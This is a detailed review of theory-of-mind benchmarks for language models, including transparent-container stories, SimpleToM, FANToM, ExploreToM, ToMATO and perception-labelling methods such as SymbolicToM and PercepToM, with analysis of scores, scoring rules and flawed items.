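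It is harder to tell how much of the remaining error concerns belief, because "recognises what is inside" both completes the account of what Anna perceived and comes very close to stating that she knows the container holds ice cream. GPT-4 then has to infer her delight from that knowledge, and what she likes from her delight. Its score of 90% shows that it could usually make these last inferences. No version of the story plainly stated that Anna saw the ice cream, so the score doesn't show that GPT-4 could have worked out her belief from such a statement.

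Pi and colleagues conclude that the models can't be relying only on superficial resemblance to training examples, because their improved stories are no closer to the classic test than the ones the models failed. But they also say that the step from looking at something to recognising it is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind, and that someone with a robust grasp of other minds should not need help with it.

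The question may have added to the difficulty. Anna reads a label marked "jam" and is delighted in the next sentence. A reader could reasonably conclude that the label delighted her and that she therefore loves jam, regardless of what she could see. Pi and colleagues did not test people, but they mention that the human participants in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) also did relatively poorly on unexpected-contents stories with transparent containers. If people often choose the label too, a score of 20% is not as bad as it looks.

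### Newer models and the glass box

By early 2026, models could solve the transparent-bag test but not the transparent-box test. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations because the published stories might have been in the models' training data. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and a Claude model, all of which write out their reasoning before answering, and also tested Claude with reasoning switched off. An answer earned full marks only if its explanation was also correct.

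Claude, GPT-5 and R1 earned full marks on both items about a transparent container with a false label, and Grok-3-mini earned full marks on one of the two. On the two items about moved objects in transparent containers, GPT-5 earned half marks and the other three models scored zero. Every model scored zero when the object was on the containers instead of in them. Without reasoning, Claude earned only half marks even on the false-label items.

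Two items per alteration is a very small test, and these models predate the best ones of late 2026. Still, Claude used the fact that people can see through a transparent container in one kind of story and ignored it in the other, so it can't have lacked the concept.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that the failed stories are obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. Claude's reasoning about one of them also fits a simpler explanation, as Claude seems to have identified the type of story and applied the usual answer. In that story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it while Adu is at school. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. In its summary, Claude wrote that Lin had moved the flower "from the chest to the suitcase", but it did not consider whether the flower was in plain view.

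The question may also have misled the models. Asking where someone will look for a flower suggests that the person can't see it, just as asking where Sally will look suggests that the marble is hidden. The bag stories don't have this problem, because nobody has to search for anything.

### Mouldy crisps in a sealed can

Ullman's alterations test whether a model infers that a character can see something, while the benchmark *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) mostly tests whether it infers that a character can't. Each story has two sentences. In the main example, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or believes. The reader has to know that the can is opaque and sealed, and that shoppers don't open food before paying for it.

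The 1,147 stories cover ten kinds of everyday ignorance. Some depend on materials, such as an opaque bag or clothing that hides a tattoo. Others depend on social facts, such as what customers never see in a restaurant kitchen, what a seller doesn't mention about a second-hand car, or what is on someone else's locked phone. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those for which three human annotators all agreed that the character would be unaware of the problem and that the proposed actions made sense.

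There are three questions about each story:

- **Mental state.** Is Mary likely to be aware that the can has mouldy crisps in it?
- **Behaviour.** Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- **Judgment.** She paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

Each has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Of the 21 models tested, these are some of the stronger ones:

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
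|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5, the newest of the 21 models, almost always answered that the character was unaware of the problem. Yet it predicted in about a third of the stories that the character would act as if they knew, and in most stories it called a sensible action unreasonable. GPT-5 also did worse than o1-preview on both applied questions, so newer models were not consistently better.

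When asked about a character's awareness, the models could evidently infer from the packaging whether the character could see what was inside. They had trouble using that inference when the question didn't ask about awareness. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o, told to think step by step, concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning covered how dangerous the snake was but not how the neighbour could know about it.

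Gu and colleagues then included the model's own answer about awareness in the prompt for the later questions. This answer works much like a sentence stating what the character perceived, except that the model wrote it. GPT-4o's accuracy on behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. On judgment, Claude reached 84.1%, but GPT-4o reached only 42.2%. Telling the models to think step by step helped less and slightly lowered one model's behaviour score.

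*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* reports a similar pattern in smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the mental-state questions correctly but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. The reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%. Briefly retraining a small part of the model on a related question with its answer raised it to only 37.1%, and combining the retraining with the reminder raised it to 69.7%. OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B answered 3.1% of the judgment questions correctly, and 42.2% when the prompt included worked examples from other scenarios. Gu and colleagues had found 88.1% and 38.5% for the same Llama model, so exact scores depend on the testing method, but the gap is large in both studies.

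The mental-state scores are less impressive than they seem, because SimpleToM has no true-belief controls. The character is unaware of the problem in every story, so "no" is always the right answer, and a model that never attributed hidden knowledge to anyone would score 100%. On the judgment question, the action is always reasonable, so a bias towards disapproval would lower the score. A model that tended to disapprove whenever a story mentioned mould or snakes would score far below 50%, even if it correctly identified the character as unaware. The behaviour scores are less affected because the question offers two specific actions, but they could still reflect a tendency to choose the safer-sounding one. Gu and colleagues found much higher behaviour scores in stories about healthcare products, and suggest that safety training might make models more alert in them.

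### Whether knowledge of materials belongs in the test

Kosinski's regatta example reflects the view that a test of belief should not depend on knowledge of glass or packaging. Someone who misjudges the material can reason correctly about belief and still be marked wrong, as probably happened to people who expected a pantry to be near a kitchen. Pi and colleagues cite Hu, Sosa and Ullman's *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), among others, for the general point that an altered story can make extra demands and so hide an ability the model has. Ullman had already acknowledged in 2023 that the errors with "on" and "in" might reflect a poor grasp of the scene rather than of minds.

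On the other view, working out what people can perceive is a large part of understanding them, and in real life we have to do it without being told who noticed what. Gu and colleagues object to benchmarks that state what characters perceive, because words like "sees" and "thinks" give a model cues about what matters and because such statements can make a story implausible, as in parts of BigToM. Ullman adds that young children already take account of whether a container is open or opaque.

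The evidence favours the second view for transparent containers. Explaining the word "regatta" would help a child who doesn't know it, but GPT-4 didn't improve when the story explained transparency. Claude applied the fact to a labelled container but not to a moved object. Similarly, the models in SimpleToM identified that Mary couldn't see into the can, but often failed to use this when predicting what she would do. In each case, the models had difficulty connecting a fact about an object to a particular person's point of view, which is what a test of theory of mind is supposed to measure.

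This argument applies only to stories that people find clear. Annotators agreed about every story in SimpleToM, but the transparent-container stories have no such check. Participants in Strachan and colleagues' study found similar stories hard. SimpleToM still needs stories in which the character can see the problem. If Mary picked up the same mouldy crisps in a clear plastic bag, a model could no longer answer correctly by assuming that shoppers never know what they are buying.

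## Hearing, being told and watching in secret

Mary would also know about the mouldy crisps if another shopper had warned her. People can learn from conversation about things they never saw, so a test designer who lets characters speak has to specify who was listening. This is harder than specifying who was in a room, because people join and leave conversations and sometimes overhear the end of one before they join it.

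### Who knows what Linda said

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, present a benchmark of 256 small-talk conversations among up to five people, who leave and return while the others keep talking. In the paper's opening example, Kailey goes to get a coffee. While she is away, Linda, David and Sally talk about Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. Kailey comes back, and nobody mentions the breed again. The questions, slightly reworded, are:

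| Question | Marked answer |
|---|---|
| What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Kailey does not know |
| Who could correctly answer "What breed is Linda's dog?" | Linda, David, Sally |
| Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? | Linda, David, Sally |

For the second question, the model has to find the breed in the conversation before working out who heard it. The third question supplies the breed. The model answers the first question both freely and by choosing between two options. It answers the other two both by listing names and by giving a yes or no for each person.

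The main score, "All", counts a set of questions as correct only if every answer except the free answer is right. The questions all depend on who heard the fact, so Kim and colleagues regard success on only some of them as "illusory" theory of mind.

The marked answers are right only if Kailey, besides being absent, was out of earshot and didn't already know the breed. The prompt that started each conversation described the characters as meeting for the first time, which would explain why Kailey knows nothing about Linda's dog. But the two sample conversations in the paper don't include this detail, and a reader who thought the speakers were old friends could reasonably assume that Kailey had met the dog.

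OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote the conversations. The researchers' program chose at random who would leave and picked one of 64 reasons, such as a coffee break or an expiring parking meter. GPT-4 then compared the conversation before and after someone joined, and listed the facts the others had mentioned only before that person joined. The questions are about those facts. The true-belief sets also include conversations in which the others tell the returning person what they were discussing.

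A character who misses part of a conversation can form a false belief as well as lack information. In one sample, while Gina is away, Anna says that she got through hard workouts by remembering why she wanted to get fit. Gina then returns and hears Anna say that upbeat songs motivate her. The marked answer is that Gina believes Anna motivated herself with upbeat songs. That is a fair guess at what Gina would infer, but "Gina doesn't know" seems just as good an answer, and it isn't one of the two options.

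### When listening starts and stops

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, needed a more exact rule because they labelled the listeners for every utterance in FANToM's shorter conversations to create Percept-FANToM. Under their rule, someone who joins a conversation counts as listening from the moment they first speak. Someone who leaves counts as listening until the end of the utterance that contains the final farewell. If that utterance says goodbye to Alice and then asks Bob a question, Alice counts as hearing the question.

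The rule for joining applies even if the newcomer starts by saying that the others are having an interesting conversation. The newcomer has obviously been listening already, but Jung and colleagues point out that it is unclear when the listening began.

Other rules would be just as easy to defend, and they would change the answers. Take this conversation:

1. Priya, Dan and Mei are chatting, and Priya says she has to take a call.
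2. Dan says goodbye to Priya and, in the same breath, tells Mei that Biscuit is a good name for her new puppy.
3. Mei tells Dan that Biscuit is a beagle.
4. Mei adds that Biscuit is terrified of the postman.
5. Priya says that she's back, and that the poor dog will get used to him.

What does Priya know about the puppy?

| Rule for when Priya is listening | Name | Breed | Fear of the postman |
|---|---|---|---|
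| Until the final farewell, then from her first words (Percept-FANToM) | yes | no | no |
| Until she says she is leaving, then from her first words | no | no | no |
| Until the final farewell, then from the earliest remark she shows she heard | yes | no | yes |

Most people would probably choose the third rule, since Priya's comment makes no sense unless she heard line 4. But applying it takes judgment, and two annotators could disagree about what a vaguer comment shows the speaker heard. The Percept-FANToM rule takes almost no judgment. When two of the researchers compared their labels for 20 conversations, they agreed on all of them. This shows that people can apply the rule consistently, but not that it correctly identifies who heard each remark.

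The problem can arise in real test items, such as the example that Jung and colleagues print. Gianna leaves to change her clothes, and Sara and Javier discuss training Javier's dog. Gianna returns and remarks on how pets strengthen "the bond", as though she had heard the end of the discussion. According to the labels, she hears nothing until she speaks.

### Scores on FANToM since 2023

In 2026, Lukas Frei tested newer models on 174 of FANToM's 870 sets of questions, chosen to keep the original mix of difficulty and length, and posted the results on LessWrong, an online forum. GPT-5.5 did best, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60%. The table compares GPT-5.5 with earlier results. The 2025 scores come from *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), which used 64 of the shorter conversations,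 with 1,086 questions.

| Year of test | Who answered | "All" score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 12.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, told to think step by step | 26.6% |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | 11.1% |
| 2025 | GPT-4o, told to think step by step | 40.7% |
| 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 37.9% |
| 2025 | o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 1.9% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 67.4% |
| 2023 | Graduate students | 87.5% |

The samples and scoring methods differ, so small gaps in this table mean little, but the rise by 2026 is too large to dismiss. The remaining gap between GPT-5.5 and people is less certain. Eleven students answered 32 sets between them and got 28 (87.5%) right, so the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The students also had fewer chances to make mistakes, because the researchers thought it redundant to ask them the yes-or-no questions. Frei used a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano,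 to grade the answers, whereas the original study used fixed rules for matching text.

One method in the 2025 results deals directly with perceptual access by having a model go through the text step by step, write down what one character perceived, and keep several weighted guesses about what that character thinks. With this method and step-by-step thinking, GPT-4o's score rose to 54.7%, well above R1's. De Haan and colleagues reanalysed the 2025 scores and found that reasoning models had their largest lead on FANToM, which they attributed to more consistent answers across questions. That can't be true of reasoning models in general, because o3-mini is a reasoning model and got almost every set wrong.

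A later test produced higher scores, but on an easier measure. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 1,805 two-option FANToM questions and scored each answer separately. Jev, a model that chooses among supplied options instead of writing text, scored highest at 79.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna, run at low reasoning effort, scored 72.2%, below the 77.6% of a GPT-3.5 model from 2023. A model that got 80% of questions right, with its errors spread at random, would get all five questions in a set right only about a third of the time. These figures therefore don't show whether models have improved on the "All" score since Frei's test.

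Frei's examples include models attributing both too much and too little knowledge to characters. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel arrives afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as knowing about the trip. In another, GPT-5.5 was too cautious about what Cash believed, although he had been there for the relevant remarks. It seems to have required him to say something that showed he had taken them in. Frei found that newer models tended to leave people out when they listed who knew something. In 2023, models had more often included people who didn't know. Telling them to think step by step reduced that error but usually led them to leave out more people who did know.

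GPT-5.5's caution counts as an error only because FANToM is scored on the convention that everyone present takes in everything they hear. That convention is reasonable for a short chat.

Some of the items are also faulty. In one, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the marked answer, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition. The model answered that he believes she does, which makes sense if he has mistaken her for Elena. FANToM's prompts may explain the confusion. The prompt for a new arrival always described the person as coming back, so a character who had never been in the conversation could announce a return. In one of the paper's samples, a man called Alec says he's back when he hasn't appeared before.

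### Stories with secrets

FANToM's conversations are natural but hard to control. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, return to generated stories with ExploreToM, a program that works out every answer from a belief record and allows many more kinds of event than ToMi. Its characters can:

- enter or leave a room;
- move an object to another container or another room;
- change an object in some other way, for example by salting an apple;
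- tell someone something privately, or tell everyone in the room;
- chat about a topic, again privately or with everyone.

By default, ExploreToM updates beliefs much as ToMi does, so everyone who witnesses an event knows that the other witnesses saw it too. Its main addition is two modifiers that create exceptions to this rule. One adds a secret witness to an action, such as someone watching through a security camera. The other removes a witness without anyone else realising, as when a phone distracts someone in the room.

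### When Ben watches unnoticed

Here is a story with a secret witness:

1. Ana puts a letter in the drawer while Ben watches.
2. Ben goes out into the hall.
3. Ana moves the letter to a tin.
4. While Ana was moving it, Ben watched her in secret.

Ana and Ben both saw the letter being moved from the drawer to the tin, so Ben knows where it is. But Ana thinks he missed the move, so she falsely believes that he still thinks the letter is in the drawer. The correct answer to "Where does Ana think Ben will look?" is therefore the drawer.

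Changing what Ben does during the move gives four cases:

| During the move, Ben is | Does he see it? | Does Ana think he sees it? | Ben's belief | Ana's belief about Ben's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the room, watching | yes | yes | tin | tin |
| in the hall, unable to see | no | no | drawer | drawer |
| in the hall, watching in secret | yes | no | tin | drawer |
| in the room, looking at his phone | no | yes | drawer | tin |

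A rule based on presence can produce only the first two rows, where Ana is right about what Ben saw. No witness set gives the right pair of answers for the third row. If Ben is in the set, the update rule for ToMi-style stories gives "tin" for both answers, because it changes Ana's belief about Ben's belief whenever both of them witness a move. If he is left out, the rule gives "drawer" for both.

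The program needs a second piece of information for every event, namely whom each person takes to have witnessed it. Let V(o, t) be the set of pairs (A, C) such that A witnesses event t and takes C to have witnessed it too. As before, L(o, t) is the container that holds object o just after event t. The rule for nested beliefs then becomes:

- A believes that C believes that o is in L(o, t), where t is the latest event for which (A, C) is in V(o, t).

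In an ordinary scene, V contains every pair of witnesses, and the new rule gives the same answers as the old one. In the secret-watching story, V contains (Ben, Ana) for the move because Ben sees Ana moving the letter, but it doesn't contain (Ana, Ben), so Ana's belief about Ben stays as it was at line 1. When Ben is looking at his phone, V contains (Ana, Ben) even though Ben saw nothing.

In ToM-bAbI, Anne can be wrong about what Sally believes only after leaving the kitchen. If Ben secretly watches Ana move the letter, Ana can be wrong about what he believes as soon as she moves it.

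ExploreToM marks secret watching explicitly, by stating after the action that someone "witnessed this action in secret (and only this action)". This makes clear who saw the event and that nobody noticed the watcher, but it can leave open what else the watcher saw. In one sample story, Addison fills a vase with sunflowers and leaves. Charlotte comes in, paints gold designs on the vase and then glues diamonds around its neck. Addison secretly witnesses only the gluing. A careful reader could conclude that Addison doesn't know about the gold designs, because she didn't watch Charlotte paint them, or that she does, because they would have been in plain view while Charlotte glued on the diamonds.

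### Private messages

A private message has a similar effect, because the people who don't receive it don't know who does. Another ExploreToM story, slightly shortened, goes like this:

1. Alexander enters the planning department and moves a map to a cardboard tube.
2. Alexander privately tells Leslie that the map is in the tube.
3. Victoria enters the planning department.
4. Leslie privately tells Peyton that the map is in the tube.
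5. Victoria moves the map to a plastic bin.

Alexander is still in the department at line 5, so he and Victoria both know that the map is in the bin. Leslie and Peyton never enter the department. They think the map is in the tube, although neither has seen it there. Alexander is right about what Leslie believes, because he gave her the information and knows that nobody has updated it. Leslie doesn't know that he saw the map move again, so she is wrong about what he believes. If nobody tells Alexander about line 4, he has no reason to think that Peyton knows anything about the map.

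The story gives no location for Leslie and Peyton, so the reader has to assume they are somewhere else. When ExploreToM has a language model turn its list of actions into fuller prose, the prompt lists texts, phone calls and whispers as possible private messages. A whisper would put Leslie in the room, where she would see Victoria move the map. But the prompt also instructs the model not to assume that someone is in a room unless the story explicitly places them there. Because these messages report real changes, ExploreToM doesn't need Hi-ToM's rule about trusting whoever left later.

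### Searching for stories that models get wrong

Most randomly generated stories are poor tests of theory of mind. Sclar and colleagues generated 1,000 stories using only the actions in ToMi. Depending on the number of people and moves, only 13% to 32% of the stories allowed a question that would have different answers for different people.

ExploreToM therefore searches for difficult stories instead of taking whatever comes up. It builds a story three actions at a time and scores each partial story s with the formula

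f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g(s) is the share of questions about the story that the target model answers correctly, and h(s) estimates how hard it will be to finish the story in line with the designer's requirements, such as the number of people. To calculate h(s), the program tries 50 random continuations and multiplies the share that fail to meet the requirements by 0.1. It then extends the partial stories with the lowest totals, which are the ones the model finds hardest and the program can most easily complete.

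The method is adapted from A*, an algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network. A* can guarantee the shortest route when distances add up along the way, but a model's accuracy doesn't add up like that, so the search can't guarantee finding the hardest story. When the researchers instead generated many stories at random and kept the hardest, using the same number of tests, the model's accuracy was only about two percentage points higher than on the stories found by the search. The stories found by the search were also shorter, by 1.6 actions on average.

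The resulting scores were very low. These are for GPT-4o in December 2024, on questions about what one person believes:

| Main events in the stories | Without secret witnesses or distractions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Objects move between containers | 40% | 25% |
| Objects move between containers and rooms | 9% | 16% |
| Objects move between containers, and people pass on news | 29% | 25% |
| People chat privately | 77% | 59% |

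Adding secret witnesses and distractions lowered accuracy in 21 of 27 comparisons across three models and nine kinds of story. However, the stories were chosen because the model failed on them, so GPT-4o's 9% score does not estimate its accuracy on ordinary stories. On a random sample of 1,000 questions about the selected stories, this time including second-order questions, GPT-4o scored 61%. The models are also two years old, and the same search could now be run on current ones.

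The table also covers secret watching only in part. Its questions are about whether a person such as Ben knows where the letter is, not about what Ana thinks Ben knows. A secret witness causes the most trouble for a simple observation rule in questions of the second kind.

Many of the errors were unrelated to differences in point of view. GPT-4o scored 37% on questions to which every character would give the same answer, compared with 58% on questions to which the characters' answers would differ. The other two models showed the same pattern. Sclar and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble keeping track of what had happened, which fits the mistakes StorySim found in its long stories.

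The marked answers seem reliable for stories written as bare lists of actions. In a human check of 100 questions about 12 stories, agreement with the marked answers was 99%. Agreement fell to 89% for stories that a language model had rewritten as fuller prose, probably because the rewriting made some facts ambiguous. The researchers use the rewritten stories only for training and test models on the bare lists.

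Training the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 questions about ExploreToM's stories raised its score from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, but its score on FANToM went from 0.3% to 0.2%. Sclar and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on FANToM to the length of its conversations, which can be more than three times as long as the longest training text. That may be right, but the model may instead have learned conventions about rooms and containers that don't help it decide who was listening to a conversation. The training stories also left out secret witnesses and distractions, so the results don't show whether training on those would help.

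### Hidden thoughts

In *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025), both characters hear everything the other says, but each is still often wrong about the other. Two copies of a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, played characters with different goals and personalities. Before each remark, the model wrote down a thought, such as what its character felt or believed the other character felt. The program passed on the remark without the thought and hid each character's goal and personality from the other.

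The 753 conversations come with about 5,400 questions about beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. The answer marked correct is the thought the model wrote for a character at that point in the conversation, and the three wrong options are thoughts the same character had at other points. If one character feels frustrated and the other writes that she seems relieved, the question belongs to a separate set about false beliefs.

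No observation rule can settle these answers. In Sally's case, the reader knows that she missed the move and can work out what she believes, whereas in ToMATO the reader sees only the spoken words and has to guess a thought that the speaker may have been hiding. On false-belief questions about intentions, people chose the marked answer 78% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini. By October 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna had correctly answered 82% of a sample of 1,396 ToMATO questions in tests by Chung and colleagues.

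## Labelling the witnesses of each event and scoring each step

When a rule does settle who perceived what, a designer can write the witness set next to every sentence. Percept-ToMi, which Jung and colleagues built in 2024 along with Percept-FANToM, does this for ToMi's stories. One of them, slightly reworded, has these labels:

| Sentence | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Ella likes the suit. | Ella |
| Ella enters the cellar. | Ella |
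| Lucas enters the cellar. | Ella, Lucas |
| Benjamin enters the porch. | Benjamin |
| The boots are in the cupboard. | Ella, Lucas |
| The cupboard is in the cellar. | Ella, Lucas |
| Lucas leaves the cellar. | Ella, Lucas |
| Benjamin leaves the porch. | Benjamin |
| Ella likes the sweatshirt. | Ella |
| Lucas enters the porch. | Lucas |
| Ella moves the boots to the pantry. | Ella |
| The pantry is in the cellar. | Ella |

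The question is where Lucas will look for the boots, and the answer is the cupboard.

With these labels, an evaluator can test a model in three ways. The model can answer the question from the story alone, as usual. It can list the witnesses of every sentence, which tests perception inference. Or it can answer the question given both the story and the correct witnesses, which tests perception-to-belief inference.

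Suppose a model wrongly answers "pantry". If it also lists Lucas as a witness to the move, its answer follows from that mistake, as it does for the child who imagines Sally watching through the doorway. If it lists only Ella, it correctly identifies that Lucas missed the move but doesn't use that fact in its answer.

### Finding the witnesses by following links

Jung and colleagues got their labels for ToMi from SymbolicToM, the belief tracker that Sclar and colleagues published in 2023. SymbolicToM represents the world as a graph, a network of links between people, objects, containers and rooms. Just before Ella moves the boots, the graph links Ella and the cupboard to the cellar, the boots to the cupboard, and Lucas to the porch. The program then processes the sentence about the move:

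1. It uses a language model trained to detect contradictions to find the links that are about to become false. Here, that is the link between the boots and the cupboard.
2. It asks a language model what state results from the action ("The boots are in the pantry") and adds a link between the boots and the pantry.
3. It follows every connection from the new link. The boots lead to the cupboard, the cupboard to the cellar, and the cellar to Ella. No path leads to Lucas on the porch, so Ella is the only witness.
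4. It deletes the link between the boots and the cupboard.

The program has to look for witnesses before it deletes the outdated link to the cupboard. Nothing in the story so far places the pantry in a room, so that link is all that connects the boots to the cellar. Without it, the program would find no witnesses.

SymbolicToM keeps a separate graph for each character's beliefs and for each chain of beliefs, such as what Ella thinks Lucas believes. It changes a graph only if everyone in the chain is a witness to the event, under the update rule described earlier. To answer "Where does Ella think Lucas will look for the boots?", it takes the graph for that chain, collects the story sentences behind its links, and asks a language model "Where are the boots?" The program has already done all the reasoning about belief, so the language model only has to find a location in a short text.

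On ToMi itself, this raised GPT-4's accuracy on second-order false-belief questions from 64% to 89%, and on second-order true-belief questions from 36% to 98%. Sclar and colleagues also wrote 100 stories for each of three new plots. One is the two-room plot described earlier. The other plots have three characters who leave a room at different times, and an object that passes through four containers. The 2023 results were:

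| Plot | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with SymbolicToM | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with SymbolicToM | GPT-3 trained on ToMi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 1% | 100% | 58% | 100% | 51% |
| Three characters | 0% | 100% | 62% | 100% | 68% |
| Four containers | 48% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 32% |

The last column is for a version of GPT-3 that had scored 98.5% on ToMi after training on 6,000 of its examples. It had evidently learned ToMi's plots rather than a general way of tracking beliefs. Much of GPT-3.5's improvement must come from no longer refusing to answer. The method didn't help every model. Google's Flan-T5-XL, for example, fell from 86% to 76% on the two-room stories.

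SymbolicToM also depends on simple wording. When Sclar and colleagues rephrased ToMi's sentences, for example by having characters "slither" into a room, the program more often added or deleted the wrong links. It still made most models' answers about beliefs much better.

### Two kinds of wrong label

Jung and colleagues ran SymbolicToM on 600 ToMi stories, each with one question. They checked 50 of the results by hand, found two kinds of error, and corrected both throughout the dataset.

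The program labelled bystanders as knowing a character's private opinion. For "Olivia loves the skirt", it listed Olivia, James and Lily, because all three were in the same room and therefore connected in the graph. Jung and colleagues changed the label to Olivia alone, since she doesn't tell anyone what she thinks.

It also assigned no witnesses to sentences that place an object in a container. In one story, "The slacks are in the pantry" had no witnesses, but the next sentence, "The pantry is in the master bedroom", had Ella and Benjamin, probably because the pantry wasn't linked to a room until then. Jung and colleagues gave both sentences the same witnesses.

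The missing witnesses are the more serious error. Anyone who worked out beliefs from the uncorrected labels would conclude that nobody ever knew where the slacks were. But SymbolicToM can recover at the next sentence, when it connects the pantry to the bedroom and gives everyone there the information linked to it.

The correction about opinions doesn't change where any character will look, but it can lower a model's score. The prompt for listing witnesses includes the rule that characters perceive every scene in their location, but not that opinions are private. A model could reasonably list everyone in the room as a witness to "Ella likes the sweatshirt" and be marked wrong.

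### Eight models in 2024

Jung and colleagues gave all three tests to eight models. On average, the models named the right witnesses for 78.1% of the sentences in ToMi and 92.6% of the utterances in FANToM, where the labels follow the joining and leaving rules described earlier. In ToMi's false-belief stories, the models' scores for listing witnesses were as follows, alongside their answers to the belief questions with and without the correct labels:

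| Model | Witnesses correct, false-belief stories | False belief, story only | False belief, labels supplied | True belief, story only | True belief, labels supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.5% | 23.7% | 43.2% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95.0% | 78.0% | 72.3% | 73.9% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 90.4% | 86.3% | 64.2% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79.8% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 48.0% |
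| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88.6% | 27.7% | 38.4% | 89.4% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 73.3% | 12.7% | 10.4% | 69.0% | 85.0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 71.8% | 80.3% | 32.0% | 45.4% | 81.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.7% | 59.7% | 60.7% | 74.3% | 89.4% |

Supplying the labels raised the average false-belief score only from 50% to 52%. Jung and colleagues conclude that the models could usually tell who perceived what but had trouble inferring beliefs from that.

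The average changed little because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. With the labels, Llama-3 did much worse on false beliefs and much better on true ones, as though the labels had made it more likely to report where the object really was. Claude 3 Haiku showed the opposite pattern. The labels clearly affected these models' answers, but not by getting them to work out what each character believed.

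On FANToM's false-belief conversations, no model got more than 4.5% of the question sets entirely right, even when given the correct labels. Part of the gap between this score and the 92.6% for labelling witnesses arises because witness lists earned partial credit for each utterance, while belief answers counted only if all five questions in a set were right. A model that labels 92.6% of utterances correctly, with its mistakes spread at random, would get ten in a row right 46% of the time.

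The belief scores were also low when nobody had a false belief. Even with the labels supplied, GPT-4o got only 2.0% of the true-belief sets right. In those conversations, the others tell the returning person what they missed. So trouble with false beliefs can't be the only reason for FANToM's near-zero scores.

A model can score highly for listing witnesses and still get the decisive sentence wrong, because every sentence counts equally. In a sample output for the boots story, the model lists Lucas as seeing Ella enter the cellar, although he hadn't arrived yet, and omits Ella from those who saw him leave. Neither mistake affects where Lucas will look, but a mistake about who saw the move would.

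Jung and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the models' scores on listing witnesses and their scores on the ordinary questions. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with eight models a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant.

### Showing the model only what the character perceived

PercepToM, Jung and colleagues' proposed method, uses the witness labels to shorten the story. The model first lists the witnesses of every sentence. A simple program then keeps only the sentences that the character in question perceived, and the model answers from those. For Lucas, the program keeps the sentences stating that he enters the cellar, the boots are in the cupboard, the cupboard is in the cellar, he leaves the cellar, and he enters the porch.

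To separate the effect of the filtering from mistakes in the witness lists, Jung and colleagues also ran this method with the correct labels. This table compares a full story that has correct labels with a story filtered using the same labels:

| Model | False belief, labels | False belief, filtered | True belief, labels | True belief, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.3% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 88.5% |
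| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 99.3% | 85.4% | 66.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38.4% | 98.7% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3 70B | 32.0% | 98.0% | 81.0% | 67.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.7% | 97.0% | 89.4% | 75.7% |

Jung and colleagues attribute the improvement on false beliefs to weak "inhibitory control", psychologists' term for the ability to ignore irrelevant information. When given the full story, the models failed to ignore the parts that the character had missed.

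This fits the results, but filtering also removes most of the task. Lucas's version of the story doesn't mention the pantry, so the cupboard is the only container left to choose. The program has already inferred what Lucas believes from what he saw, and the model only has to find the location in the text. The prompt also describes the remaining sentences as the scenes that Lucas "knows about".

Filtering made four of the five models worse at true-belief questions. The filtered stories evidently contained the necessary information, since Claude 3 Sonnet answered 98.7% of these questions correctly. With SymbolicToM, all five models scored at least 99.7%, and Jung and colleagues suspect this is because it replaces "Where will Bob look for the celery?" with "Where is the celery?" If so, mentioning a person looking for something was enough to make GPT-4o name the wrong place about a third of the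 time.

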